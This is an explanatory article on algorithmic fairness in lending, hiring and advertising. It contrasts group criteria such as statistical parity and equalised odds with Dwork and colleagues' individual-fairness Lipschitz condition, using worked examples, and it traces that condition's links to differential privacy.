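# Equal treatment and equal outcomes in algorithmic decisions: fairness through awareness and the debate it began

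## Equal treatment, equal outcomes and the trouble with matching group rates

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when software that scores, ranks or sorts people treats them fairly. Computer scientists, philosophers and lawyers work on it, and most of their examples are decisions about loans, job interviews, university places and bail. The field has two competing ideas of equality. Individual fairness is the view that a decision procedure is fair when people who are similar for the task at hand get similar treatment. Group fairness is any requirement that some statistic of the decisions, such as the acceptance rate or the error rate, be equal across social groups.

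Suppose two people apply to the same bank for the same loan, one from the ethnic majority and one from a minority. They have the same income and debts, and have paid their bills equally well for ten years. Individual fairness requires the bank to give them the same chance of a loan, regardless of how it treats other applicants. Group fairness, in its simplest form, requires the bank to accept majority and minority applicants at the same overall rate, but doesn't specify how it should treat this pair. A bank can easily satisfy one requirement and violate the other. If a smaller share of the minority has a good payment record, a bank that judges every record by the same standard will lend to a smaller share of the minority. If it then lowers the threshold for minority applicants until the two rates match, it may approve the minority applicant and reject the majority applicant, even though their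 records are identical.

### The group criteria and why they collide

A classifier is a rule that assigns each person an outcome, here a loan or no loan. Many lenders compute a score, a number that rises with the estimated chance of repayment, and lend to everyone above a threshold. A protected group is one, defined for example by race or sex, that lawmakers or the classifier's designer want to shield from discrimination. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the trait the lender is trying to predict, in this case the share who would repay.

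Statistical parity requires that each group receive each outcome at the same rate. If Ŷ = 1 stands for a loan and A for group membership, then Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) must equal Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). Equalised odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), compares only people with the same true outcome Y, so Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) must equal Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y) for each y. The groups must therefore have the same true positive rate, which is the chance of a loan among people who would repay, and the same false positive rate, which is the chance among people who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires equality only among those who would repay. Calibration requires the lender's scores to match repayment rates within each group, so 70% of the people given a 70% chance of repaying should repay.

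Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B would repay. With a perfect predictor, it lends to exactly those people. This satisfies calibration and also equalised odds, since the true positive rate is 100% and the false positive rate is zero in both groups. Statistical parity fails by 30 percentage points. To restore it, the lender has to make mistakes on purpose. It can lend to 50 people in each group, making 30 loans in B that will go bad; lend to 20 in each, turning away 30 people in A who would have repaid; or lend to 35 in each, making 15 errors of each kind. Hardt and colleagues count this heavily against parity, because a perfect prediction "can hardly be considered discriminatory as it represents the actual outcome". That is persuasive about the prediction, but a perfect predictor can't show whether the base rates themselves reflect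 an older injustice, for example because lenders long charged group B more for the same loan.

Real predictors make errors, so the remaining criteria cannot all be met when base rates differ. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that unless prediction is perfect or base rates are equal, a score calibrated within each group must have different averages in the two groups, either among people with the trait or among people without it. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a related result for yes-or-no predictions. If base rates differ and positive predictions are equally reliable in both groups, an imperfect predictor must have unequal false positive or false negative rates.

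Suppose that, in each of the same two groups, the lender approves 80% of those who would repay, and 80% of approved borrowers do repay. That makes 40 good loans and 10 bad ones in A, and 16 good loans and 4 bad ones in B. The false positive rate is then 20% in A (10 of the 50 people who would default) and 5% in B (4 of 80), so someone who would default is four times as likely to get a loan if they belong to A. Chouldechova was addressing a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many US courts consult on a defendant's risk of reoffending. It wrongly marked Black defendants as high risk far more often than white ones, while its defenders pointed out that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both. In the data she used, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so an equally reliable label made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

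### Like cases and credit cards

The idea behind individual fairness is much older than any of these statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the consistency principle, that like cases should be treated alike, to Plato's *Laws* and Aristotle's *Politics* and *Nicomachean Ethics*. The ancient version added that unequals have no claim to equal treatment. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) says that individual fairness corresponds to this principle, and reports the old objection that the principle is empty until someone specifies which similarities matter. Both sides of the COMPAS dispute could have cited it. According to the encyclopedia's *Algorithmic Fairness* entry, the principle could mean that people equally likely to reoffend should get the same score, or that people with the same score should be equally likely to reoffend.

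*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which appeared in print in 2012, turned the maxim into mathematics before that dispute. It proposed measuring how far apart any two people are for a given task and forbidding a classifier to treat them more differently than that distance allows, a constraint known as the Lipschitz condition. Its motivating example came from advertising. In August 2010 The Wall Street Journal's *On the Web's Cutting Edge, Anonymity in Name Only* described how a tracking company, [x+1], profiled people from a single click. The company correctly guessed that one visitor was a young parent in Colorado Springs who lived on about $50,000 a year, shopped at Wal-Mart and rented children's videos. The bank Capital One used these guesses to decide instantly which credit cards to show first-time visitors to its site. [x+1] sorted people into 66 segments,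 including "White Picket Fences", which held 25-to-44-year-olds with children, some college education and a median household income just above $50,000.

Dwork and colleagues saw a risk of steering in this, the illegal practice of guiding minorities towards worse credit offers. Fox News carried Capital One's reply that it suggested products and left visitors free to explore and apply for any of the others. That reply does little to rebut a charge of steering, which concerns the products a bank shows to different people, though it would rebut a charge of refusing customers.

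### Why leaving out race or sex does not work

The description of "White Picket Fences" doesn't mention race, but that doesn't settle whether a bank's use of it is fair. Fairness through blindness is the attempt to be fair by withholding group membership from the decision rule. It fails because the other data often contain enough information to reveal membership anyway, a problem called redundant encoding. This can happen without anyone intending it or knowing about it. Dwork and colleagues argued that months or years of online activity very possibly reveal a person's demographic group even after the site deletes the field that states it. They pointed to a 2009 study of Facebook by Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, who could predict whether a man was interested in men from the stated preferences of his male friends.

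Later measurements support this, though how much the remaining data reveal about a protected trait varies widely. For *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues wrote 100 synthetic résumés without names for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two sexes. Language models inferred ethnicity with F1 scores (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.925 to 0.997, and sex with scores of 0.911 to 0.980. When the researchers removed the added details, one model's ethnicity score fell from 0.972 to 0.130, and the languages accounted for nearly all of the drop. The 18 models tested also tended to prefer résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men, although the qualifications were identical. The researchers had chosen markers that were easy to recognise, so the near-perfect scores are at the upper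 end of what to expect. Ordinary credit data reveal less. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring* (2026), a model predicting applicants' sex from the remaining fields reached an AUC of at most 0.65, which means it could tell a random man from a random woman about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A lender could respond by also finding and deleting the fields that hint at group membership. Sharma (2026), writing from the lending company Upstart, lists ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as common examples in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* and describes how hard such proxies are to identify. A natural test calls a field a proxy if one of its values makes membership in a group at least 95% likely. If the group is half the population, that value must be 19 times as common inside the group as outside it. If the group is 3% of the population, the value must be about 614 times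 as common, so the test will rarely protect the smallest minorities. Sharma proposes requiring the same strength of evidence for every group instead. Some proxies also help predict repayment, as the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst point out in a passage quoted in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), and a lender who deletes them judges everyone less accurately.

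Leaving group membership out of a model can also cause errors when the other data don't reveal it. The same facts may predict different outcomes in different groups, and a model that ignores the group will miss the difference. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, audited about 80,000 personal loans from a US platform whose model used neither race nor sex. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to every group should earn roughly the same return. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%; loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, against 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The platform did not share its own risk score, so the auditors trained a model on the same data, also without race or sex. It overestimated the risk of women, to their disadvantage, and underestimated that of Black borrowers, to their benefit. Adding race and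 sex to the model corrected both errors, but US fair lending law forbids lenders to do so.

### Equal rates, wronged individuals

If hiding the group fails, a regulator might look only at results and demand statistical parity, which means that members of the protected group are as likely as anyone else to get each outcome. Dwork and colleagues grant that this has real merits. Redundant encodings no longer matter, because even software that can work out who belongs to the group must accept its members at the common rate. But they object that a decision-maker can satisfy parity and still wrong people badly, and they give three cases.

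"Fairness Through Awareness" calls the first problem with matching group rates reduced utility. In its example, a minority's most talented students go into science and engineering and its less talented ones go into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An employer who knows only the majority's pattern looks for talent among finance graduates and hires from both groups at the same rate. It gets the majority's best people but passes over the minority's best for weaker candidates. The employer bears no ill will, but it errs by ignoring group membership, so the example counts against blindness as much as against parity.

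The self-fulfilling prophecy is a worse problem, as the two groups of 100 illustrate. Suppose the lender grants 20 loans in each group, choosing 20 of the 50 people in A who would repay and 20 of the 80 in B who would not. The acceptance rate is 20% in both groups, so parity holds exactly, yet all 20 people in B who would have repaid are refused loans. A year later, the lender's records show that every borrower from A repaid and every borrower from B defaulted. Anyone who trains the next model on those records will produce one that avoids lending to group B.

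Dwork and colleagues admit that such conduct is senseless, because the lender deliberately loses its own money to build a case. But a careless lender can produce nearly the same result. If it picks its 20 borrowers from B at random, about four will repay, and B's record will still look much worse than A's. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen without any plan when the lender has little or no data on one of the groups. A milder form apparently occurs in hiring, where some firms under audit make sure to interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest ones.

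The remaining case, subset targeting, exploits the fact that parity for a whole group does not guarantee parity for its parts. An advertiser can show a product to equal shares of the minority and the majority, choosing minority members who are likely to want it and majority members who are very unlikely to. Both groups see the advertisement at the same rate, but a click on it reveals a good deal about who belongs to the minority. In the paper's grimmer example, the law protects people with HIV, and an insurer wants to avoid those among them who have AIDS. The insurer puts everyone with AIDS into one category of customer, adds HIV-negative people until the category holds the same share of them as of people with HIV, and then refuses to deal with anyone in it. It turns away both populations at the same rate, yet it has excluded every person with AIDS and lost only a little of its other business.

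These arguments count against parity as a sufficient test of fairness, but a fair procedure might still need parity among other things. Dwork and colleagues go on to build a method that imposes parity.

### A catalogue of discriminatory practices

An appendix to the paper, "Catalog of Evils", lists six practices that a good definition of fairness should rule out. The list is informal, but it is useful for checking both blindness and parity.

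The first practice on the list is blatant explicit discrimination, in which the decision-maker tests for membership in the protected group and treats members worse. Blindness prevents this but little else on the list. Discrimination through redundant encoding replaces the explicit test with one that is equivalent in practice. Its best-known form is redlining, which means denying or limiting financial services in particular neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are people of colour or poor. A more general practice is to cut off business with any segment of the population in which the protected group is over-represented, even if the group is not a majority there. If the group makes up 10% of the population and 20% of the segment, its members are more than twice as likely as everyone else to be cut off. All of these practices lower the protected group's acceptance rate, so a parity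 check will normally expose them.

The list also includes the self-fulfilling prophecy, which parity permits, as the loan example showed. Parity also permits reverse tokenism, a term the paper coined. Ordinary tokenism means accepting one member of a minority for show. In reverse tokenism, a bank expects to be accused of refusing someone because of her group, so it also refuses one obviously stronger applicant from outside the group and can then cite that person as proof of its fairness. One refusal barely changes an acceptance rate, so group statistics won't reveal the tactic. The injustice is visible only when someone compares the stronger applicant with similarly qualified people who got loans.

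### Parity for many groups at once

Defenders of group criteria have a good reply to at least part of this. If parity between two broad groups permits abuse inside them, one can demand parity for the smaller groups as well. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) describe a population split evenly and independently by race and by sex, and a classifier that accepts exactly the Black men and the white women. It accepts half of all men, half of all women, half of all Black people and half of all white people. This satisfies parity for both race and sex, but the classifier rejects every Black woman. They call this fairness gerrymandering, and they found similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data, though no one had designed the classifiers to produce them.

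Their remedy is to choose in advance a large family of subgroups, defined by combinations of protected attributes, and to limit the unfairness to all of them at once. For each subgroup, its share of the population multiplied by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate may not exceed a small number γ. The gap is weighted by size because rates can't be estimated reliably for a handful of people, but this weakens the protection for small subgroups. With γ at 0.01 and an overall acceptance rate of 50%, a lender may reject every member of a subgroup that makes up 2% of the applicants.

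The family cannot include every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of the people it got wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore restrict themselves to families with a simple structure. Even then, checking a classifier is as hard as a learning problem that no known efficient method solves in the worst case. Ordinary heuristics do better in practice. The researchers tested them on records of 1,994 US communities, with 18 protected attributes mostly to do with race. One program predicted which communities had high crime, while a second searched for the subgroup whose false positive rate was furthest from the overall rate, and the first had to correct for it. The resulting predictor had useful accuracy and much smaller disparities between subgroups.

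This approach has become the usual starting point for fairness across combined attributes, and *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) still presents it that way. One complaint is that it gives no rule for when to stop dividing people into smaller groups. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) counts six options for religion, seven for race, twenty for country of origin and three for sexual orientation in a typical survey. These make 2,520 combinations, and most samples will run out of people long before that. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) points out that in a very small subgroup even the most extreme disparity may prove nothing. If a lender refuses half of all applicants and also all four members of some subgroup, chance alone would produce that result one time in sixteen, or about 6%, which is above the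 customary 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

Within those limits, subgroup parity prevents gerrymandering and much of subset targeting. The insurer's scheme fails if AIDS as well as HIV counts as a protected attribute and the group is large enough for the rule to cover. Subgroup parity doesn't prevent reduced utility or the self-fulfilling prophecy, because the subgroups are defined only by protected attributes, and being a good borrower is not one of them. A lender could choose bad borrowers over good ones within every subgroup and still approve all the subgroups at equal rates.

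Equalised odds, a different group criterion, can detect the self-fulfilling prophecy. In the loan example, 40% of the good payers in A got a loan and none of those in B did, so equalised odds is violated. But checking it requires knowing who would have repaid, and a lender never learns that about the people it refused. Suppose the lender did know, and lent to 20 of the 50 good payers in A, 8 of the 20 in B, and nobody else. The true positive rate would be 40% in both groups and the false positive rate would be zero, so equalised odds would be satisfied. Yet the lender could have picked those 28 people by month of birth. An applicant born in March could get a loan while one born in October with the same payment history was refused, and none of these rates would support a complaint. A rule that gave the refused applicant grounds for complaint would have to compare individuals, which requires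 some account of who is similar to whom.

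## The rule that similar people get similar chances

The rule that Dwork and colleagues proposed assumes that a measure of similarity between people is already available. It applies to a set V of individuals, such as a bank's loan applicants, and a set A of outcomes, which in the simplest case are yes and no. A similarity metric d gives each pair of people x and y a number d(x, y), which measures how different they are for the purposes of one task. A randomised classifier M gives each person a probability of each outcome instead of a fixed outcome. If Mx, the set of probabilities for person x, is a 90% chance of a loan and a 10% chance of refusal, the bank decides by a random draw with those odds.

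The remaining ingredient is a measure D of how much two people's probabilities differ. The Lipschitz condition says that, for every pair of people x and y,

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

Two people's chances may differ by no more than the distance between them under the metric. The name comes from mathematics, where a Lipschitz function's output can change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

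Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives the example of two college applicants who have similar grades and test scores and went to the same high school, but one comes from a less wealthy family. The metric ignores family wealth and puts them at a distance of 0.01. An algorithm, perhaps because it learned from past admissions, gives one applicant a 0.9 chance of admission and the other 0.7. The usual choice for D is the statistical distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of outcome probabilities. The chances of admission differ by 0.2 and so do the chances of rejection (0.1 and 0.3), so the statistical distance is half of 0.4, or 0.2, which is twenty times what the metric allows. To comply, the college has to bring the two chances of admission within one percentage point of each other, which it can do by raising the lower one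 or lowering the higher one.

If the metric depends only on payment history, the lender who chose among good payers by month of birth also violates the condition, because the applicants born in March and October are at distance zero and must have equal chances. So does a lender who sets out to build a bad record for group B. If a good payer in B is at distance zero from a good payer in A, the lender can't accept one and refuse the other. This all depends on having a sensible metric, which is hard to find.

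Whatever the metric, a classifier can satisfy the condition by giving everyone the same probabilities, because D(Mx, My) is then zero for every pair and d(x, y) is never negative. A bank can comply by lending to everyone, lending to no one or giving everyone a 30% chance of a loan. The condition limits how differently people are treated, but not how well they are treated overall, so a college that rejects all its applicants satisfies it. Fleisher argues that the able applicants could still complain of unfairness.

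The condition also doesn't require a bank to treat different people differently, and it doesn't rank them. A distance of 0.4 between two borrowers doesn't determine which of them should have the better chance. Dwork and colleagues regard this as useful because two advertisers can use the same metric even if one wants to reach people with good credit and the other wants to reach people with poor credit.

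A metric must also obey the triangle inequality, which means that the direct distance between two people is never longer than a route through a third. Fleisher notes that Dwork and colleagues rely on this in their proofs but say in a footnote that the definition itself only needs distances that are never negative, are the same in both directions and are zero from a person to herself. The difference hardly matters for the condition itself. Suppose a regulator breaks the inequality by setting d(x, y) = 0.1, d(y, z) = 0.1 and d(x, z) = 0.9. The chances of x and z still can't differ by more than 0.2, because each is within 0.1 of y's.

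### Why the rule compares chances

The condition would be nearly useless if decisions were fixed. The statistical distance between two fixed decisions is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ, so any two people less than 1 apart would have to get the same decision. If 101 loan applicants are lined up from the best payment record to the worst, with neighbours 0.01 apart, a bank that accepts the first must accept the second, and so on down to the last. If the bank assigns chances instead, it can give the first applicant a 100% chance of a loan, the second a 99% chance and the last no chance.

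The Lipschitz condition rules out sharp cutoffs unless the regulator writes a jump into the metric at the cutoff. Fleisher reports an objection by B. Johnson and Jordan (2018), who used a distance to formalise the old maxim that like cases should be treated alike, and found that it rules out, for example, a minimum driving age. Someone a day too young is almost identical to someone a day older, so both would need almost the same chance of a licence. Most people would accept the age limit anyway because it is simple and predictable.

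Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) proved in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that, if people's features vary continuously, a designer who replaces lotteries with a random choice among a few fixed rules can't fully satisfy the condition. At least one of the rules must accept some people and refuse others, and two people on either side of its boundary can be as similar as one likes. With 100 equally likely rules, those two will get different decisions at least 1% of the time. Adding more rules makes the violation smaller but never removes it.

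### Two measures of difference

Statistical distance is simple, but it ranges only from 0 to 1, so the metric must use the same scale, with very similar people near 0 and very different people near 1. It also measures only the absolute gap between probabilities, which can be small even when the relative difference is large, a problem when an outcome is rare. If one person has a 0.1% chance of seeing an offer and another has a 1.1% chance, the statistical distance is 0.01, though the second person is eleven times as likely to see it.

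Dwork and colleagues suggest that a relative measure, D∞, may be better. It is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between two people's probabilities of the same outcome, with the larger probability divided by the smaller. The condition D∞(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) means that no outcome may be more than e^d(x, y) times as likely for one person as for the other. The regulator can set distances as large as it likes. At a distance of 0.01 the factor is about 1.01, and at a distance of 3 it is about 20, which is hardly a constraint.

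In the college example, the ratio of the admission chances is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, but the ratio of the rejection chances is 0.3/0.1, or 3. D∞ is therefore the logarithm of 3, about 1.1, which is far above the allowed 0.01. Complying is also much harder under D∞. If one applicant has a 0.9 chance of admission, the other can have anything from 0.89 to 0.91 under statistical distance, but only about 0.899 to 0.901 under D∞, because D∞ also depends on the ratio of the small rejection chances. D∞ is never smaller than the statistical distance, so a classifier that satisfies the condition under D∞ also satisfies it under statistical distance.

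Under D∞, if x is certain to be accepted, everyone at a finite distance from x must be certain to be accepted too. Their chance of refusal can be at most some multiple of x's, and x's is zero.

### The best fair rule for the decision-maker

Many classifiers satisfy the condition, so Dwork and colleagues choose among them according to the decision-maker's interests. They describe these interests with a loss function L(x, a), the loss if person x gets outcome a. They then choose everyone's outcome probabilities to make the average expected loss as small as possible, while each pair of people satisfies the Lipschitz condition and each person's probabilities add up to 1.

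This is a linear programme, because the loss and all the constraints are sums of the unknown probabilities multiplied by fixed numbers. For a yes-or-no decision under statistical distance, each pair contributes two constraints, which prevent x's chance minus y's, and y's minus x's, from exceeding d(x, y). The constraints under D∞ are also linear, because each limits one probability to at most a fixed multiple of another. Computers can solve such programmes in a time that grows only polynomially with the numbers of people and outcomes.

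Take a bank with three applicants, where d(A, B) = 0.1, d(B, C) = 0.3 and d(A, C) = 0.4. Accepting A gains the bank 3, and accepting B or C costs it 1 each. Left alone, it would accept A, refuse the others and make 3. Under the condition with statistical distance, if A's chance is p, then B's must be at least p − 0.1 and C's at least p − 0.4. As long as p is 0.4 or more, the bank's expected gain is at most

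3p − (p − 0.1) − (p − 0.4) = p + 0.5.

This rises with p, so the bank should accept A for certain. (When p is below 0.4, C's chance can be zero and the gain rises even faster with p.) The best fair chances are therefore 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.6 for C, which are worth 3 − 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.5. The condition halves the bank's profit and gives B and C, whom it would otherwise have refused, a good chance of a loan.

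The rule can also hurt applicants. Suppose accepting A gains the bank only 1.5. Each increase in A's chance beyond 0.4 now forces equal increases for B and C, which cost the bank more than A brings in. The bank does best by giving A, B and C chances of 0.4, 0.3 and 0, for an expected gain of 0.3. It therefore refuses A 60% of the time, even though she would be a profitable customer, because of her similarity to B and C.

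With the original gains and the same distances, D∞ gives a different result. If A is certain to get a loan, everyone else must be too. The bank still does best by guaranteeing A a loan, so it accepts all three and makes 1. A bank restricted to fixed decisions would do the same. The comparison is slightly unfair to D∞, because a metric designed for it would put people who really differ much further apart.

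Most later work has kept this formulation, usually with a constant that multiplies the distance. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, still call it canonical, but they object that a few difficult comparisons can force large changes in the whole classifier and make its predictions worse. The number of comparisons is also a problem, since 10,000 applicants make almost 50 million pairs. Several methods therefore apply the condition only to pairs within some distance of each other.

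How much this relaxes the rule depends on whether other people fall between the two who are no longer compared. If the bank checks only pairs at most 0.3 apart, it stops comparing A with C, but nothing changes because both are still compared with B. If it checks only pairs at most 0.2 apart, C is compared with no one, so the bank can refuse her outright and its profit rises to 2.1.

Zhao and Ng compare each person's prediction with a weighted average of the predictions for similar people, and penalize large gaps when training the model. An auditor can use the comparison to see which individuals stand out, which a list of offending pairs doesn't show directly. But the method doesn't guarantee similar chances for every pair of similar people. Someone with a 0.5 chance, whose two equally close neighbours have chances of 0.1 and 0.9, matches the average exactly but could still complain about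 the neighbour with 0.9.

### From chances to decisions

After a bank has computed each applicant's chance of approval, it still has to draw at random to decide whom to approve, and the Lipschitz condition doesn't specify how to make the draws. Suppose two identical applicants each have a 50% chance. If the bank makes a separate draw for each, half the time it will accept one and refuse the other. This satisfies the condition, but the refused applicant may still object, and whether her complaint is justified is a moral question about lotteries.

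Wu and colleagues studied a simple alternative that uses the same random threshold for everybody. The bank draws one number between 0 and 1 and accepts each person whose chance of acceptance is at least that high. Everyone keeps the same chance as before, and two people get different decisions only when the number falls between their chances. In the three-person case, the bank accepts all three applicants 60% of the time, A and B 30% of the time, and A alone 10% of the time. The expected profit is still 1.5, and identical people always get identical decisions.

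Wu and colleagues proved that no method of turning chances into fixed rules preserves fairness better than a shared threshold. An earlier method, which in effect gave each person a separate threshold, could treat nearly every pair about as unfairly as coin tosses would. But a shared threshold makes the total unpredictable. If 1,000 applicants each have a 50% chance of a loan, separate draws would produce about 500 loans, while a shared draw would produce 1,000 or none. A bank could not plan on that basis, so Wu and colleagues also designed a compromise in which similar people usually share a threshold and others usually don't. It keeps the totals steadier with a modest loss of fairness.

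Randomised decisions can also give the same person different answers on different days, which a persistent applicant can exploit. If C has a 60% chance of acceptance and the bank makes a new draw each time she applies, her chance of being accepted at least once is 84% after two attempts and about 94% after three. The bank can prevent this by making one draw per person and keeping the result.

Violations are also hard to prove from decisions alone. The rule allows two people at a distance of 0.01 to have chances of 0.9 and 0.89, and separate draws will give them different results about 19% of the time. A refused applicant who points to a nearly identical successful one has therefore given very little evidence of a violation. She or a regulator would need to see the probabilities.

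### The data owner and the vendor

Dwork and colleagues did not want fairness to depend on the goodwill of the company making the offer. They divide the work between a trusted data owner, which holds people's data, and a vendor, which wants to classify those people and which nobody has to trust. In their advertising example, the tracking company [x+1] is the data owner and Capital One is the vendor. A tracking company is a questionable choice for the trusted party, but the mathematics would work equally well with a public body as the data owner.

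The vendor uses the loss function to specify how much it would gain or lose from putting each kind of person in each category. The data owner then solves the linear programme, draws a category for each person from the resulting probabilities, and tells the vendor only the category. The vendor can base the loss function on any amount of market research, but the solution must satisfy the Lipschitz condition, however much the vendor would gain from an exception. Dwork and colleagues hoped that this guarantee would free vendors from worrying about regulators.

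The vendor can't break the condition either, whatever it does with the categories. Suppose the data owner puts x in categories 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and y with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The statistical distance is 0.1. If the vendor shows its best card to everyone in category 1 and half of category 2, x has a 0.65 chance of seeing it and y has a 0.55 chance, a gap of 0.1. If it chooses categories 1 and 3, both have a 0.7 chance, so there is no gap. No policy based on the categories can produce a gap above 0.1, because the vendor applies the same rule to everyone in a category, and x and y differ only in how likely they are to land in each one. The same holds under D∞ and when the vendor's policy is random.

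This protection holds only if the vendor knows nothing about a person except the category. A bank that also sees a visitor's postcode, or asks for her salary on the next page, can treat two people in the same category differently, and the theorem no longer applies. Lenders normally have such extra information, since a bank has to identify its borrowers before it pays out any money. The model therefore fits choosing which advertisement to show a stranger much better than deciding on her loan application.

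Where no such division of labour exists, a regulator can use the condition to test somebody else's classifier. Dwork and colleagues credit Boaz Barak with observing that the metric may then draw on data the classifier never had. For example, a lender's model might ignore disability, while the regulator's metric includes it in measuring how alike two applicants are.

The condition applies to pairs of people, so it doesn't by itself make two groups' acceptance rates equal. The rates can differ more when the metric places the groups as a whole farther apart.

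### The link to differential privacy

The relative measure comes from differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about a database without exposing anyone in it. Dwork introduced it in 2006 with Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith. The database's curator adds random noise to each answer. The standard requires that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a small number the curator chooses, so an analyst who sees the answer can't tell with any confidence whether a particular person is in the data.

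Differential privacy is the Lipschitz condition under D∞ with databases in place of people. Let V be the set of possible databases, A the set of possible answers, and the distance between two databases ε times the number of records in which they differ. If ε is 0.1, the probability of any answer can differ by a factor of at most about 1.11 between databases that differ in one record, and about 1.35 between those that differ in three. The loss function also has a counterpart, since an analyst wants answers close to the truth, much as a vendor wants outcomes close to its commercial ideal. The fairness condition generalises differential privacy by allowing any set of individuals and any metric.

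Privacy researchers soon made the same generalisation. In *Broadening the scope of Differential Privacy using metrics*, Chatzikokolakis, Andrés and colleagues replaced the count of differing records with an arbitrary distance. Their example is a phone user who doesn't mind revealing that he is in Paris rather than New York, but would prefer not to reveal that he is at the Moulin Rouge rather than in his office. Geographical distance suits this case because nearby places must produce similar reports, while distant ones need not. The researchers describe the work of Dwork and colleagues as an application of the same extended definition, with distances measured between people instead of secrets.

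Chatzikokolakis and colleagues also showed how such a guarantee limits what someone can learn about the secret, and their result applies to the vendor too. Suppose a vendor knows that a visitor is one of two people at a distance of 0.1 and thinks each equally likely. Seeing the visitor's category can shift the odds by a factor of at most e^0.1, so the vendor's confidence in either one can rise from 50% to at most about 52.5%. If the two differ only in religion or in health, the vendor learns almost nothing about that difference from the category. Statistical distance doesn't guarantee this limit, because it allows a rare category that only one of them can enter.

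### How much fairness costs

The linear programme finds the best fair classifier for a given set of people, but it gives no general idea of how large the loss will be, and it can be slow to solve. *A Graph-Based Framework for Extending Metric Differential Privacy Mechanisms* (2026) studies the same kind of programme in privacy research, where it assigns each possible secret a random substitute. It reports that the number of unknowns grows with the square of the number of secrets, and the number of constraints with up to the cube, so a thousand secrets would mean a million probabilities and up to about a billion constraints. *DISTA-LP* (2026) still describes a linear programme over a finite set as the common way to compute an optimal mechanism, but researchers put much of their effort into breaking the programme into smaller pieces.

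Dwork and colleagues offered a faster method for a special setting in which each outcome corresponds to a person. Giving x the outcome y means treating x in the way ideal for y, for example by showing x the advertisement designed for y. The loss is the distance d(x, y), so it is zero when everyone gets the treatment designed for them. But that would usually violate the condition, because two similar people would be certain to get different treatments.

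Their solution is the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Kunal Talwar had invented for privacy. It gives x the treatment designed for y with a probability that shrinks exponentially as the distance between x and y grows. *Metric geometry of the privacy-utility tradeoff* (Boedihardjo, Strohmer and Vershynin, 2024) uses a version in which that treatment has a weight of e^(−d(x, y)/2), and dividing each weight by the total gives its probability. If there are three other people, at distances of 2, 4 and 10 from x, then x gets her own treatment 66% of the time and theirs 24%, 9% and 0.4% of the time. There is no programme to solve, because each person's probabilities follow directly from her distances to the others.

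The formula in *Fairness Through Awareness* leaves out the division by 2, and without it the mechanism can violate the condition. Moving from x to y can then change the weight of each treatment by a factor of up to e^d(x, y), and the total of the weights by up to the same factor. Halving the exponent keeps the combined change within e^d(x, y). The correction affects the constants in the paper's results but not their general form.

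Whether the mechanism's loss is small depends on how many ways people can differ. The paper measures this by the doubling dimension. A ball is everyone within a given distance of some person, and the doubling dimension is the smallest k such that 2^k balls of half the radius can cover any ball. If people differ only in a credit score, they lie on a line, where two intervals of half the length cover any interval, so k is 1. If they differ in two independent ways, they lie on a plane, where covering a disc takes seven discs of half the radius, so k is nearly 3. Databases in differential privacy have a very large doubling dimension, but Dwork and colleagues expected many metrics in machine learning to have a small one.

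"Fairness Through Awareness" proves that if k, roughly the number of ways in which people differ, is fixed and no two people are extremely close together, the average loss of the exponential mechanism stays below a constant, however many people there are. When some people are extremely close, the data owner can treat each tight cluster as one person, for a small extra loss. A bank with a million customers therefore need not lose more per customer than one with a thousand. But the constant grows at least exponentially with k. The proof contains a factor of roughly (k + 2)!, which is 6 when k is 1 and about 479 million when k is 10, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful in practice for people who differ in ten ways.

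They also proved that for each k there are populations with a doubling dimension of about k in which any classifier that satisfies the condition under D∞ has an average loss at least proportional to k. This is because in many dimensions a person can have a huge number of moderately similar neighbours who are very different from one another. In the proof, with k at 10, a typical person x has about 105,000 such neighbours within a distance of 10. If the classifier were accurate, each neighbour would get a treatment close to the one that suits her at least half the time. The condition would then require x to get a treatment close to that neighbour's with a probability of at least half of e^−10, or about 0.000023. These probabilities concern separate sets of treatments, so they can't add up to more than 1, but 105,000 of them add up to about 2.4, so an accurate classifier can't satisfy the condition.

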